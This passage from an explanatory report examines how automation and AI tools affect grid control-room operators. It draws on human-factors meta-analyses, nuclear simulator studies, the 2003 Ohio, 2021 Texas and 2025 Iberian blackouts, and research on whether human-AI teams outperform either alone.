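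After a sudden failure, a control room operator might have to select a new region for the AI to study, enter which breakers are out of use and read the AI's options, all while taking calls from field crews. An operator working by hand would take the same calls but would not have to keep the software up to date.

The National Academies point out that companies usually automate so that people can do something else, and that people then pay less attention to the automation. A manager may reasonably see an operator with little to do as spare capacity, but basing staffing on an average shift causes problems.

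In a hypothetical control room, two operators each look after one region. On an ordinary shift, each handles 12 cases of congestion at 15 minutes apiece, which is 180 minutes of work. A new tool then takes over ten of the twelve cases, leaving each operator with 70 minutes of work: 30 on the other two cases and 40 watching the tool. The company gives both regions to one operator, who at 140 minutes is still less busy than before. Then a storm makes the forecasts useless, and within an hour the tool hands back four cases in each region. The operator now has 120 minutes of work to do in that hour, whereas two operators would have had 60 minutes each.

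The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is enough to show, without an experiment, that this result is possible. How often it occurs depends on staffing decisions, which laboratory studies do not capture.

According to the National Academies, Kaber and Endsley (2004) found that the level of automation mainly affects awareness, while the share of time spent under automation mainly affects workload. A company that fixes a problem with one may therefore still have a problem with the other.

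### How the effects combine in a takeover

An operator who has to take over from a machine can suffer from all of these effects at once. The illustrative times below compare an operator who has been managing congestion by hand with one who has spent months supervising a tool. In both cases, a remedy is due within eight minutes.

| Step | Working by hand | Supervising a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
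| Work out the state of the grid | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Find a remedy | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Check it | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 7 minutes | 12 minutes |

Noticing the problem one minute late would not by itself make the remedy late, and either of the two-minute delays alone would make it only one minute late. Together, the three delays put the remedy four minutes past the deadline. If the same operator now also covers a second region, a call from there delays the remedy further.

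The delays can also make one another worse. An operator who is short of time may skip the second step and use a familiar remedy, which could be wrong if the tool has since changed the grid's layout. Over time, operators who feel out of practice may rely on the tool more, and so practise even less.

Endsley's account of the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows several of these links. Late in the flight, the crew accepted air traffic control's offer of a different runway, so they had to find new charts and reprogram the flight computer while descending. They entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, but in the computer's database "R" meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew did not notice for more than a minute. They then spent several minutes trying to understand what had happened and turned back towards their course, but the aircraft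 was still descending, and they seem to have had no idea how close the ground was.

The crew were highly experienced, so lack of skill is not an obvious cause. The late change added work, and the crew did not notice the computer's mistaken route, then spent the time they needed to check their height trying to understand it. The experiments support individual links in this chain but do not measure the whole chain, so the combined effect on a grid operator could be larger or smaller than the sum in the table.

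### What more reliable AI would change

With better AI, operators would have to take over less often, but they could be less prepared each time. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. In the version the National Academies quote, the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when it fails. Both the effect and the strength of the evidence vary by mechanism.

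| Mechanism | Evidence | Likely effect of more reliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lost awareness | Good in laboratory tasks, mixed among professionals | Fewer takeovers, but a poorer grasp of the grid in each |
| Complacency | Well established, including among experts | Fewer failures to catch, but less checking |
| Automation bias | Well established with older decision aids | Less wrong advice, but more trust in what remains |
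| Skill loss | Good for long disuse, early for AI | Less practice, so faster loss |
| Badly timed workload | Reasonable in aviation, mostly argument on staffing | Less work on average, with peaks wherever the AI still fails |

Whether a more reliable tool makes the grid safer depends on how much its reliability improves. If a tool fails in 10 of every 1,000 cases and operators catch 80% of the failures, two get through. If a better version fails in five cases but operators become less watchful and catch only 60%, two still get through. If it fails in only one case, at most one failure gets through, even if nobody is watching. In this example, complacency can cancel out a twofold improvement but not a tenfold one, unless the remaining failures do much more harm.

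An AI tool's failures may well make operators perform worse if they happen close together. A tool that fails once in 1,000 cases, at random, gives operators one problem at a time. But if a tool with the same average failure rate fails mainly during storms, an operator who has not solved a case by hand since the previous winter could have to solve several within an hour.

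## Does more automation always make operators worse at handling its failures?

Many human-factors researchers believe that a higher degree of automation helps people and machines together do routine work better and makes the work less demanding for people, but also leaves people less aware of the process and less able to cope when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Experiments with students mostly support it, while the few experiments with professionals in realistic settings mostly do not. None of the experiments described here involved grid operators.

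Operators can become worse at handling an automated tool's failures and still do better overall. Suppose a tool that chooses remedies saves operators one minute in each routine case of congestion but adds ten minutes to their recovery whenever it fails. If it fails in 5 cases out of 1,000, it saves 995 minutes and adds 50. The tool is still worth having unless a minute lost during a failure does about 20 times as much harm as a minute lost in routine work. The harm might be that much greater on a grid, because a late remedy can let a second line trip.

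### What the 2014 meta-analysis found

The main evidence for the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. They pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at zero, and the order was always clear.

They also ranked the results, counting only statistically significant differences, and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the most automated of three tools gives significantly better results than the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs agree and one is a tie, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. Tau would be the same whether the best tool saved five seconds or five minutes, so the averages below measure how consistently an effect appeared, not its size.

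| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Positive / none / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 |

Automation's benefit to routine performance is clear, but the other results are less consistent. On one-tailed tests, the awareness result only just reached the usual 5% threshold and the workload result just missed it. The awareness measure is also questionable, because the researchers counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, when a person can follow wrong advice for other reasons.

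The most influential claim for designers is that the harm rises sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared tools on either side of this boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. The claim is plausible, since people who choose an action themselves have to learn about the situation first. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and both tested students. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results. The claim is a good hypothesis, but two experiments can't establish a general rule.

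Onnasch and colleagues also rejected the idea that a medium degree of automation is best. They found no degree below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks, and recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure is very important.

### What happened with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed nuclear operators. They used data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Eight crews of three worked in a simulator of a whole plant, where software helped them through operating procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation.

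Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system, in which 16 small pilot valves had to open and close. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the software could not continue. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. A new disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, then set off the relief system again, as did an automatic reactor shutdown. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant.

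| Measure | Change as automation increased |
|---|---|
| Response time | None detected |
| Task performance | None detected |
| Workload | None detected |
| Situation awareness | Rose |
| Operators' rating of their cooperation with the automation | Fell |
| Operators' rating of out-of-the-loop difficulty | Rose |

The rise in awareness was the opposite of what the trade-off predicts, and automation accounted for about 30% of the variation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

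Two other simulator studies provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an earlier experiment at the French electricity company EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the researchers detected no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, though a table in the same presentation lists them as licensed. They also worked alone and did not have to use the software.

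In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when systems failed. Analysts searched the records for times when crews seemed out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. However, the experiment varied the displays, staffing and difficulty, but not the degree of automation, so it can't show how crews would have done with less automation.

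### Was it a proper test?

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and other researchers behind the meta-analysis replied that the Halden experiment had not properly tested the trade-off, because a valve had failed, not the automation. Their paper was titled *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. The trade-off concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or gives wrong advice. Automation that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation might help more.

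This objection is partly right. The stuck valve did stop the software from continuing, and it may not matter much to an operator whether the cause was a bug or a valve. Many real failures begin with equipment or bad data. But the software did not recommend a wrong action, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether crews would have caught one. The nearest grid equivalent is a switching sequence that stops because a breaker has jammed, which is a different problem from a tool proposing the wrong breaker.

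Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A grid operator could know that a certain line is critical but not that it has reached 95% of its limit. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the questionnaire by noting that it detected differences between scenarios in another experiment at Halden. That shows the questionnaire measures something, but not that it measures what an operator needs to know when taking over. The rise in awareness is therefore weaker evidence against the trade-off than it first appears.

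A simpler problem is that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues also thought the operators' reports deserved more weight, since they felt further out of the loop as automation increased. They might have felt this way because the software was unfamiliar, but their reports are a reason to look harder for an effect on performance.

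Finally, eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They had added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (its statistical power). This makes a large effect in those scenarios unlikely, although a smaller one could still matter.

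The debate continued in 2024, partly over the repeated use of the same failure. Each crew faced a stuck valve in all four conditions, so the failure can hardly have surprised them by the last one. The researchers had randomised the order of the conditions, and crews still varied widely in whether they found the block-valve solution and how soon they used it again. But randomising the order only spreads the effects of learning across the conditions, so later failures would still be less surprising than the first.

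The Halden experiment is good evidence that more automation does not always impair trained crews, but it does little to show that crews can safely take over from a tool that has made a bad choice.

### Newer experiments

Recent laboratory work supports part of the trade-off but shows an important exception. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software changed an aircraft's height itself. The software missed 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups. Students with the highlighting tool resolved the missed conflicts faster, as the trade-off predicts.

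With either tool, the students also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after reporting higher workload or more fatigue than usual for them. They resolved more when their trust was higher than usual, which does not fit the simple view that trust makes people careless.

Another air traffic control simulation, with 192 participants, produced a very different result. The software failed only once. People who relied on highlighting alone were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the failure than people whose software resolved conflicts automatically. They seem to have depended on the highlights to know where to look. When people had both kinds of automation and only the automatic resolution failed, they noticed almost 24 seconds sooner than those with automatic resolution alone, and missed the failure less often. But when both kinds failed together, they were 15 percentage points more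 likely to miss it.

The lower degree of automation was therefore more dangerous when it failed. If a tool that only lists overloads misses one, the operator cannot choose a remedy for it. A grid company could make the same mistake by assuming that such a tool is safe because the operator still chooses the remedy.

Evidence from nuclear plants is mixed. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. The more automated procedures improved performance and reduced workload, but operators' situation awareness fell, contrary to the Halden result. Lower awareness does not necessarily reduce performance by the same amount. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two, so researchers have to measure operators' recovery from automation failures directly.

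Halden has also begun experiments on the kind of failure that its earlier work left out. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes scenarios in which automation hides a fault, works against another automatic system or continues without detecting that equipment has failed. Each operator works alone in a simulator of a small modular reactor. The presentation sets out a programme running to 2026 but gives no results. Its scenarios are closer to the failures a grid company should worry about, although operators tested alone don't get the help that colleagues would normally give them.

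### Which evidence fits grid control better?

Grid operators resemble the Halden crews more than they resemble students. They train for the job, know their equipment and work with colleagues who may notice what they miss. They also have displays that show the state of the grid independently of any advice. The 192-person experiment suggests that a second source of information like this helps as long as it stays reliable. The displays will not be reliable if they use the same faulty data as the AI.

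Which evidence applies to a grid tool could depend on the task it automates. At Halden, the software helped crews through a procedure that experts had already written. Grid software that carries out a familiar switching sequence is closer to that case. A congestion tool that searches for a remedy, or software that invents a switching sequence, does work the operator would otherwise have to think through, which makes it more like the tools that chose actions in the student experiments.

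The trade-off also depends on how quickly the operator must act. It hardly applies to a relay that clears a short circuit, because no operator could take over in time. It probably also matters little when a day-ahead plan proves faulty in the morning and the congestion is not due until evening, because the operator has hours to rebuild an understanding of the grid. The danger is greatest in between, when an overload leaves ten or twenty minutes, which is enough for a prepared operator but perhaps not for one who must first work out what is happening on the grid.

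Neither side has adequately tested rare failures. The software Griffiths and colleagues used failed in one conflict out of five, and the Halden crews faced a stuck valve in every scenario. A good grid tool might work for months before an operator sees its first serious error. People often detect a first failure poorly and do better with later ones, so both sets of experiments could understate the problem.

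For now, a TSO should expect operators to recover from failures somewhat less well when a tool chooses the remedy, and should test for this before deployment. It should not assume that the effect will grow with every added function, or that tools that only analyse information don't cause it.

### What would a decisive experiment measure?

The experiment should vary one tool and keep the rest of the control room the same, because overall levels of automation are hard to rank. In a 1998 study, experts had classed six nuclear scenarios by their overall level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices did, they could justify almost any ranking. A grid control room, with its relays, voltage controllers and automatic reserves, would be just as hard to rank as a whole.

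Operators from several TSOs could work in their usual teams with one of three versions of a congestion tool. The first would list overloads, the second would also offer several remedies, and the third would choose one remedy for the operators to approve. All three would use the same calculations, so differences in accuracy could not explain the results. A fourth group would use its existing tools for comparison.

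The teams would need several weeks of ordinary shifts in which the tool worked well. Each team would then meet a single unexpected failure, with about 15 minutes to prevent a cascade. For some teams the tool would stop working. For others it would miss an overload or, in the versions that propose remedies, recommend a harmful one. The researchers would measure:

- in routine work, the minutes of overload and the cost of the remedies
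- just before the failure, situation awareness, using probe questions
- after the failure, the time until the team noticed it and the time until the grid was N-1 secure again
- whether the team chose a workable remedy before the last time to decide
- workload, and which screens the operators checked

Allowing only one failure per team would preserve the surprise but require many teams. If recovery times typically varied by three minutes, comparing two groups would take about 26 teams in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 minutes. With three operators per team, that comparison would need about 156 people, and testing the other versions of the tool or the different kinds of failure would require more.

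The researchers should also decide in advance how much delay a grid could tolerate. If they set the limit at one minute, a tool would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the extra recovery time lay below one minute. A result of "no significant difference" would not be enough. For example, an average delay of 30 seconds with an interval from −2 to +3 minutes would not be significant, but it would not rule out a delay above the limit.

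## What have real blackouts shown about operators and automation?

The three emergencies described here struck Ohio in 2003, Texas in 2021, and Spain and Portugal in 2025. The alarm software, grid models, relays and power station controls involved were conventional, and AI had no known part, so the events are evidence about dividing work with conventional automation. Unlike the simulator experiments, they involved grid operators in real emergencies, but nobody controlled the conditions, so causes are harder to identify.

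### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout hit an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. It began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the power company FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon's events in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

The trouble started at MISO, the reliability coordinator that supervised FirstEnergy. Every five minutes, MISO's computers ran a state estimator, a program that turns measurements from across the grid into the single consistent picture that contingency analysis starts from. At about 12:15 pm the estimator gave a bad result because its model still showed an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst turned off the five-minute trigger to look for the problem, fixed it, and ran the estimator manually, getting good results shortly after 1 pm,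 but then forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch.

Staff discovered this at about 2:40 pm. By then another line had tripped, in southern Ohio, and the model was wrong again. An engineer suspected that line at 3:09 pm, but an operator mistakenly said it was in service, so the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work with the line in it. The analysis ran successfully at 3:41 pm and was fully automatic again at 4:04 pm, two minutes before the cascade began.

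Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's alarm software had stalled shortly after 2:14 pm while processing an alarm, and the operators received no more alarms. Most of the control system still worked and kept sending accurate data to neighbouring control rooms. But FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm software, so the afternoon seemed uneventful to its operators.

The backup arrangements made things worse. At 2:41 pm the server that hosted the alarms failed, and its programs, including the stalled one, moved automatically to a second server, which failed at 2:54 pm. Both failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who had restarted the first server by 3:08 pm. Their diagnostics showed everything running, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff had not told the operators about the failures and did not ask them whether alarms were coming in again.

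The operators did get warnings by phone. At 2:27 pm a line that FirstEnergy shared with neighbouring American Electric Power (AEP) tripped and reclosed. AEP called five minutes later to ask about it, and again at 3:19 pm with confirmation from the relay. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms and concluded that there was no problem. From about 3:35 pm the Perry nuclear plant called three times to report voltage spikes, and MISO called about a possible overload. At 3:42 pm an operator finally told IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating.

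By then FirstEnergy had lost three major lines. Each had touched an overgrown tree while carrying less than its emergency limit.

| Time | Line | Load as a share of emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 pm | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32 pm | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41 pm | Star–South Canton | 93% |

After the first line tripped, the grid was no longer N-1 secure, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under the rules to correct this. Its operators did not know the line was out. They had a contingency analysis program, but its automatic mode had had problems since 1995, so they had to run it manually, and nobody used it that afternoon. The second line tripped 26 minutes after the first. Power moved onto smaller lines, which sagged and failed in turn. At 4:06 pm the Sammis–Star line tripped, and the failure spread beyond Ohio within minutes.

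### Who was supposed to notice?

Automation failed several times before the operators lost awareness of their grid, and each time someone was in a position to notice.

| Function given to a machine | Who was placed to notice its failure | Their cue | When they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running MISO's grid model every five minutes | The analyst who had turned off the trigger | No new results | About 2:40 pm, roughly an hour and a half later |
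| Raising alarms at FirstEnergy | The operators | No alarms, slow screens, phone calls | 3:42 pm, 88 minutes later |
| Moving programs to a backup server | The IT staff | Automatic pages | Promptly, but they missed the frozen alarms |
| Telling MISO that the first line was out | MISO's operators | Breaker alarms that they had to look up to identify the line | That evening |

FirstEnergy had not clearly made anyone responsible for checking that its automated alarms still worked, so it is hard to say who was expected to notice when they failed. The task force found that the company had no procedure for keeping operators informed about the condition of their monitoring tools, or for testing those tools properly after a repair. The IT staff, who looked after the computers, received the pages, but the operators, who looked after the grid, did not.

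The cues were also weak. Operators hope for silence, so it did little to alert them. The slow screens were more noticeable, since a display that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take up to 59, but a slow computer does not obviously mean that a line has tripped. The phone calls were the best evidence, but they reached different operators, who rarely passed on what callers had told them. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for transmission, and they kept separate handwritten logs. They also had no wall map of the grid on which a missing line might have stood out.

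Cutting demand also had to be done by people. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to disconnect customers when voltage fell, and few of the breakers it could have used had remote control. At about 3:45 pm, 21 minutes before the Sammis–Star line tripped, the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but the operators did not try to cut demand. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the line tripped could have averted the wider blackout, though it thought that 3:46 pm might already have been too late. A better alarm system would have helped only if it had given operators enough time to recognise the emergency and carry out the cuts.

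### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour between the first line trip and the cascade, while operators in Spain had seconds in the blackout of April 2025. That blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage, and it cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment and sustains their electric and magnetic fields. A surplus raises voltage, but power stations can absorb it, as can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the grid when voltage is high and disconnect when it is low.

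ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout, led by two experts from unaffected TSOs. According to the briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), voltage began to vary significantly at 10:30 am. Later in the morning, power repeatedly oscillated between regions. Voltage fell during these oscillations, so shunt reactors, which lower voltage, had to be disconnected. The Spanish and French TSOs damped the oscillations, but their measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised voltage again, though it was still within the permitted range.

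At 12:32 pm about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The rest of the sequence took 24 seconds:

- **12:32:57:** 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada.
- **12:33:16:** Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17:** A further 928 MW disconnected across several provinces.
- **12:33:19:** Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- **12:33:21:** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

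Generators that disconnected could no longer absorb reactive power, so voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Operators were responsible for only one of the main ways to stop this.

| Means of control | How it worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Operators switched them by hand | There was no time to connect the remaining capacity |
| Conventional power stations | Their own controls adjusted reactive power | The support was not effective, and some stations departed from the requirements |
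| Wind and solar farms | They kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | They did not respond to voltage |
| Generator protection | It disconnected generators automatically | Many settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs |
| Load shedding | It disconnected demand automatically | It operated, but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage |

Load shedding is designed for a shortage of power, and here the automatic system worked as intended but in a situation it was not designed for. Shedding load helps frequency recover, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage.

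The panel listed manual switching of reactors as one of several interacting causes. It did not conclude that operators had made an error, and it left questions of liability to national authorities. Power Magazine reports that operators had disconnected some of the reactors only minutes earlier and had no time to decide on and carry out the switching needed to reconnect them. According to pv magazine, they also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

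It is less clear whether automatic reactors would have prevented the blackout. EPRI found that Spain made little use of automatic switching for such equipment, which reduced the grid's ability to respond quickly. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish TSO, responded to criticism by saying that its reactors had worked correctly but, as static devices, could not replace the continuous control that power stations were supposed to provide. Automatic switching could have brought unused capacity in sooner, but a reactor that is either on or off cannot follow rapid changes in voltage smoothly.

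The panel's recommendations cover most of the weak points in the table. It wants generators to provide voltage control that responds to changing conditions. It also wants better protection settings and defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes. Enlit World reports that the panel also addressed the automatic activation of reactors and called on TSOs to keep enough fast-acting reactive power in reserve and set suitable alarms. Under this division, machines would handle voltage from second to second after people had made sure they had enough capacity.

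Spain has begun using renewable generation to help control voltage. By October 2026 Red Eléctrica had enabled 15 gigawatts to do this, about 46% of the capacity that could, according to Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*. The regulator counted an increase of 5 gigawatts in three months.

### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, operators kept a serious power shortage from becoming a complete collapse after extreme cold had shut down many power stations and grid frequency was falling. Accounts of blackouts naturally focus on what operators failed to do, so they can give too little attention to successes like this.

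Community Impact (2021) reports the account given by the head of ERCOT, the Texas grid company. In the early hours of 15 February, operators had already ordered local companies to cut 2,000 MW of demand. When frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, they ordered another 3,000 MW, which helped for only a few seconds. At 1:55 am, with frequency at about 59.3 hertz and an estimated four minutes and 37 seconds left before a statewide blackout, they ordered 3,500 MW more. Two minutes later, frequency was back to about 59.7 hertz. They ordered a final 2,000 MW at 2:00 am, bringing the total to 10,500 MW.

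Texas also had automatic load shedding, but the shortage lasted for days, and operators had to keep deciding how much demand to cut and where. *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), from the US energy regulator FERC, reports that operators manually cut between 10,000 and 20,000 MW on 15 and 16 February, or 14% to 28% of ERCOT's peak demand, and that the manual cuts continued for nearly three days to keep the grid reliable. FERC staff later praised the operators for preventing a worse catastrophe, according to RTO Insider's *Praise for ERCOT Operators’ Performance in February 2021*.

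The cuts were so large that operators had to disconnect circuits reserved for automatic load shedding. Relays could then no longer disconnect those circuits if frequency suddenly fell, so the manual cuts weakened the automation that was supposed to protect the grid if operators responded too slowly. A designer who treated manual and automatic load shedding as independent safeguards would have overestimated the protection they gave.

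In Texas, more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. But the operators there had a clear signal in the falling frequency and a way to cut demand within minutes, both of which FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. Neither would have helped much in Spain, where the decisive events took less than half a minute and cutting demand was the wrong remedy.

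### How much can investigations tell us?

Investigators can pick out the warnings that mattered because they know how the day ended, but operators had to judge those warnings among others that were wrong or ambiguous. In Ohio, AEP staff decided at 3:20 pm to treat their own correct relay reading as a "fluke". A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna–Juniper line fail but reported the wrong line, and a FirstEnergy operator who checked that line found power still flowing through it. Judging whether the operators should have believed the callers sooner would require knowing how often similar calls on ordinary afternoons were not followed by a serious problem, which an investigation of a single afternoon cannot show.

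One FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry at 2:14 pm about the loss of alarms, but the task force could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or later. If the operator wrote it then, someone knew about the failure almost at once, and the main problem was that other operators did not find out, which would call for better communication between them. If the entry was added later, the problem was that nobody noticed the failure, which would call for an alarm system that reports its own failure.

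The panel that investigated the blackout in Spain lacked some of the data it needed. In passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), it explains that owners of some generators had no fault recordings, so it could not find out why those units had tripped. It also had trouble putting some events in order because the clocks on different equipment did not agree closely enough. The cascade lasted only 24 seconds, so an error of a few seconds, which would hardly matter in the Ohio timeline, could make an effect appear to come before its cause.

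Each blackout also had several causes, which makes it impossible to say how much was due to the division of work. The task force named four groups of causes in Ohio, including poor planning and untrimmed trees. If FirstEnergy had trimmed the trees, the silent alarms might have done little harm. Investigators can simulate what would have happened without some factors, but a factor can be necessary for a blackout without being the best one to fix. For example, they found that if a power station that failed at 1:31 pm had stayed in service, losing the first line would not have left the grid exposed to dangerous overloads, but they did not regard the station's failure as the start of the blackout.

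The companies involved may also dispute the explanation. Red Eléctrica (2026) emphasises that at least nine generators disconnected incorrectly while voltage was within its limits, far more than the single loss that N-1 security covers. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the large power companies blame Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with too few conventional generators to control voltage. The two accounts imply different remedies.

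The most important missing evidence is how operators handled similar failures that didn't lead to a blackout. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm software had failed before. Suppose it had failed 20 times, and operators had noticed within five minutes the first 19 times. The blackout report would describe only the twentieth failure. It would read much the same if operators had usually taken an hour to notice and been lucky with the weather. Yet the two histories would justify very different decisions about whether to rely on operators to notice a silent failure.

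A grid company could collect this evidence cheaply by recording every failure of a monitoring tool, how long it took someone to notice, and what alerted them.

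## When do a human and an AI together outperform either alone?

An operator who reviews an AI's advice may catch its mistakes but may also overrule it when it is right. Whether the review helps depends on which happens more often and on what the grid company compares the result with. Researchers call it augmentation when a human and an AI together do better than the human alone, and synergy when they do better than either alone.

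Suppose operators working without AI handle 70 of 100 cases of congestion well, an AI working alone handles 90, and operators using the AI handle 85. The team achieves augmentation because it does better than the operators alone, but not synergy, because it does worse than the AI alone. If the law or company policy requires a person to decide, augmentation is the more useful standard. If the AI could act alone, involving the operators means five fewer cases are handled well, so the company needs some other reason to involve them, such as keeping them in practice.

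### What experiments up to 2023 found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They converted the 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team's average was 2.3 points below the other average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

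| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

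On average, people did better with AI than without it, but human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams fell short of that standard in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an operator does with a table of switching plans. They may have exceeded it in creation tasks, such as writing, but only 34 results came from these tasks and the confidence interval includes zero.

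Which side was better alone made the largest difference. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments they pooled were not designed to test it.

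In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as with decision-support tools in control rooms. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, so they provide very little evidence about whether dividing the work is better than having a person review the AI's output.

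The results also varied widely. About 98% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular tool. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models existed, and none of the findings above is specific to grid control.

### Has newer AI changed the result?

The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to search for new experiments, read them and extract the results. In the October 2026 version, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and in these, people with AI did worse than either the person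 or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments changed this to g = −0.20.

Synergy has not necessarily become rarer, since the confidence interval for the new loss (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps the one from 2024, but the figures show that more capable AI has not made it the normal result. Many of the models in these experiments are well behind those now available, because the pipeline includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear.

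Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task came closer than other teams to outperforming both people alone and AI alone. This is encouraging for a grid company, but the researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

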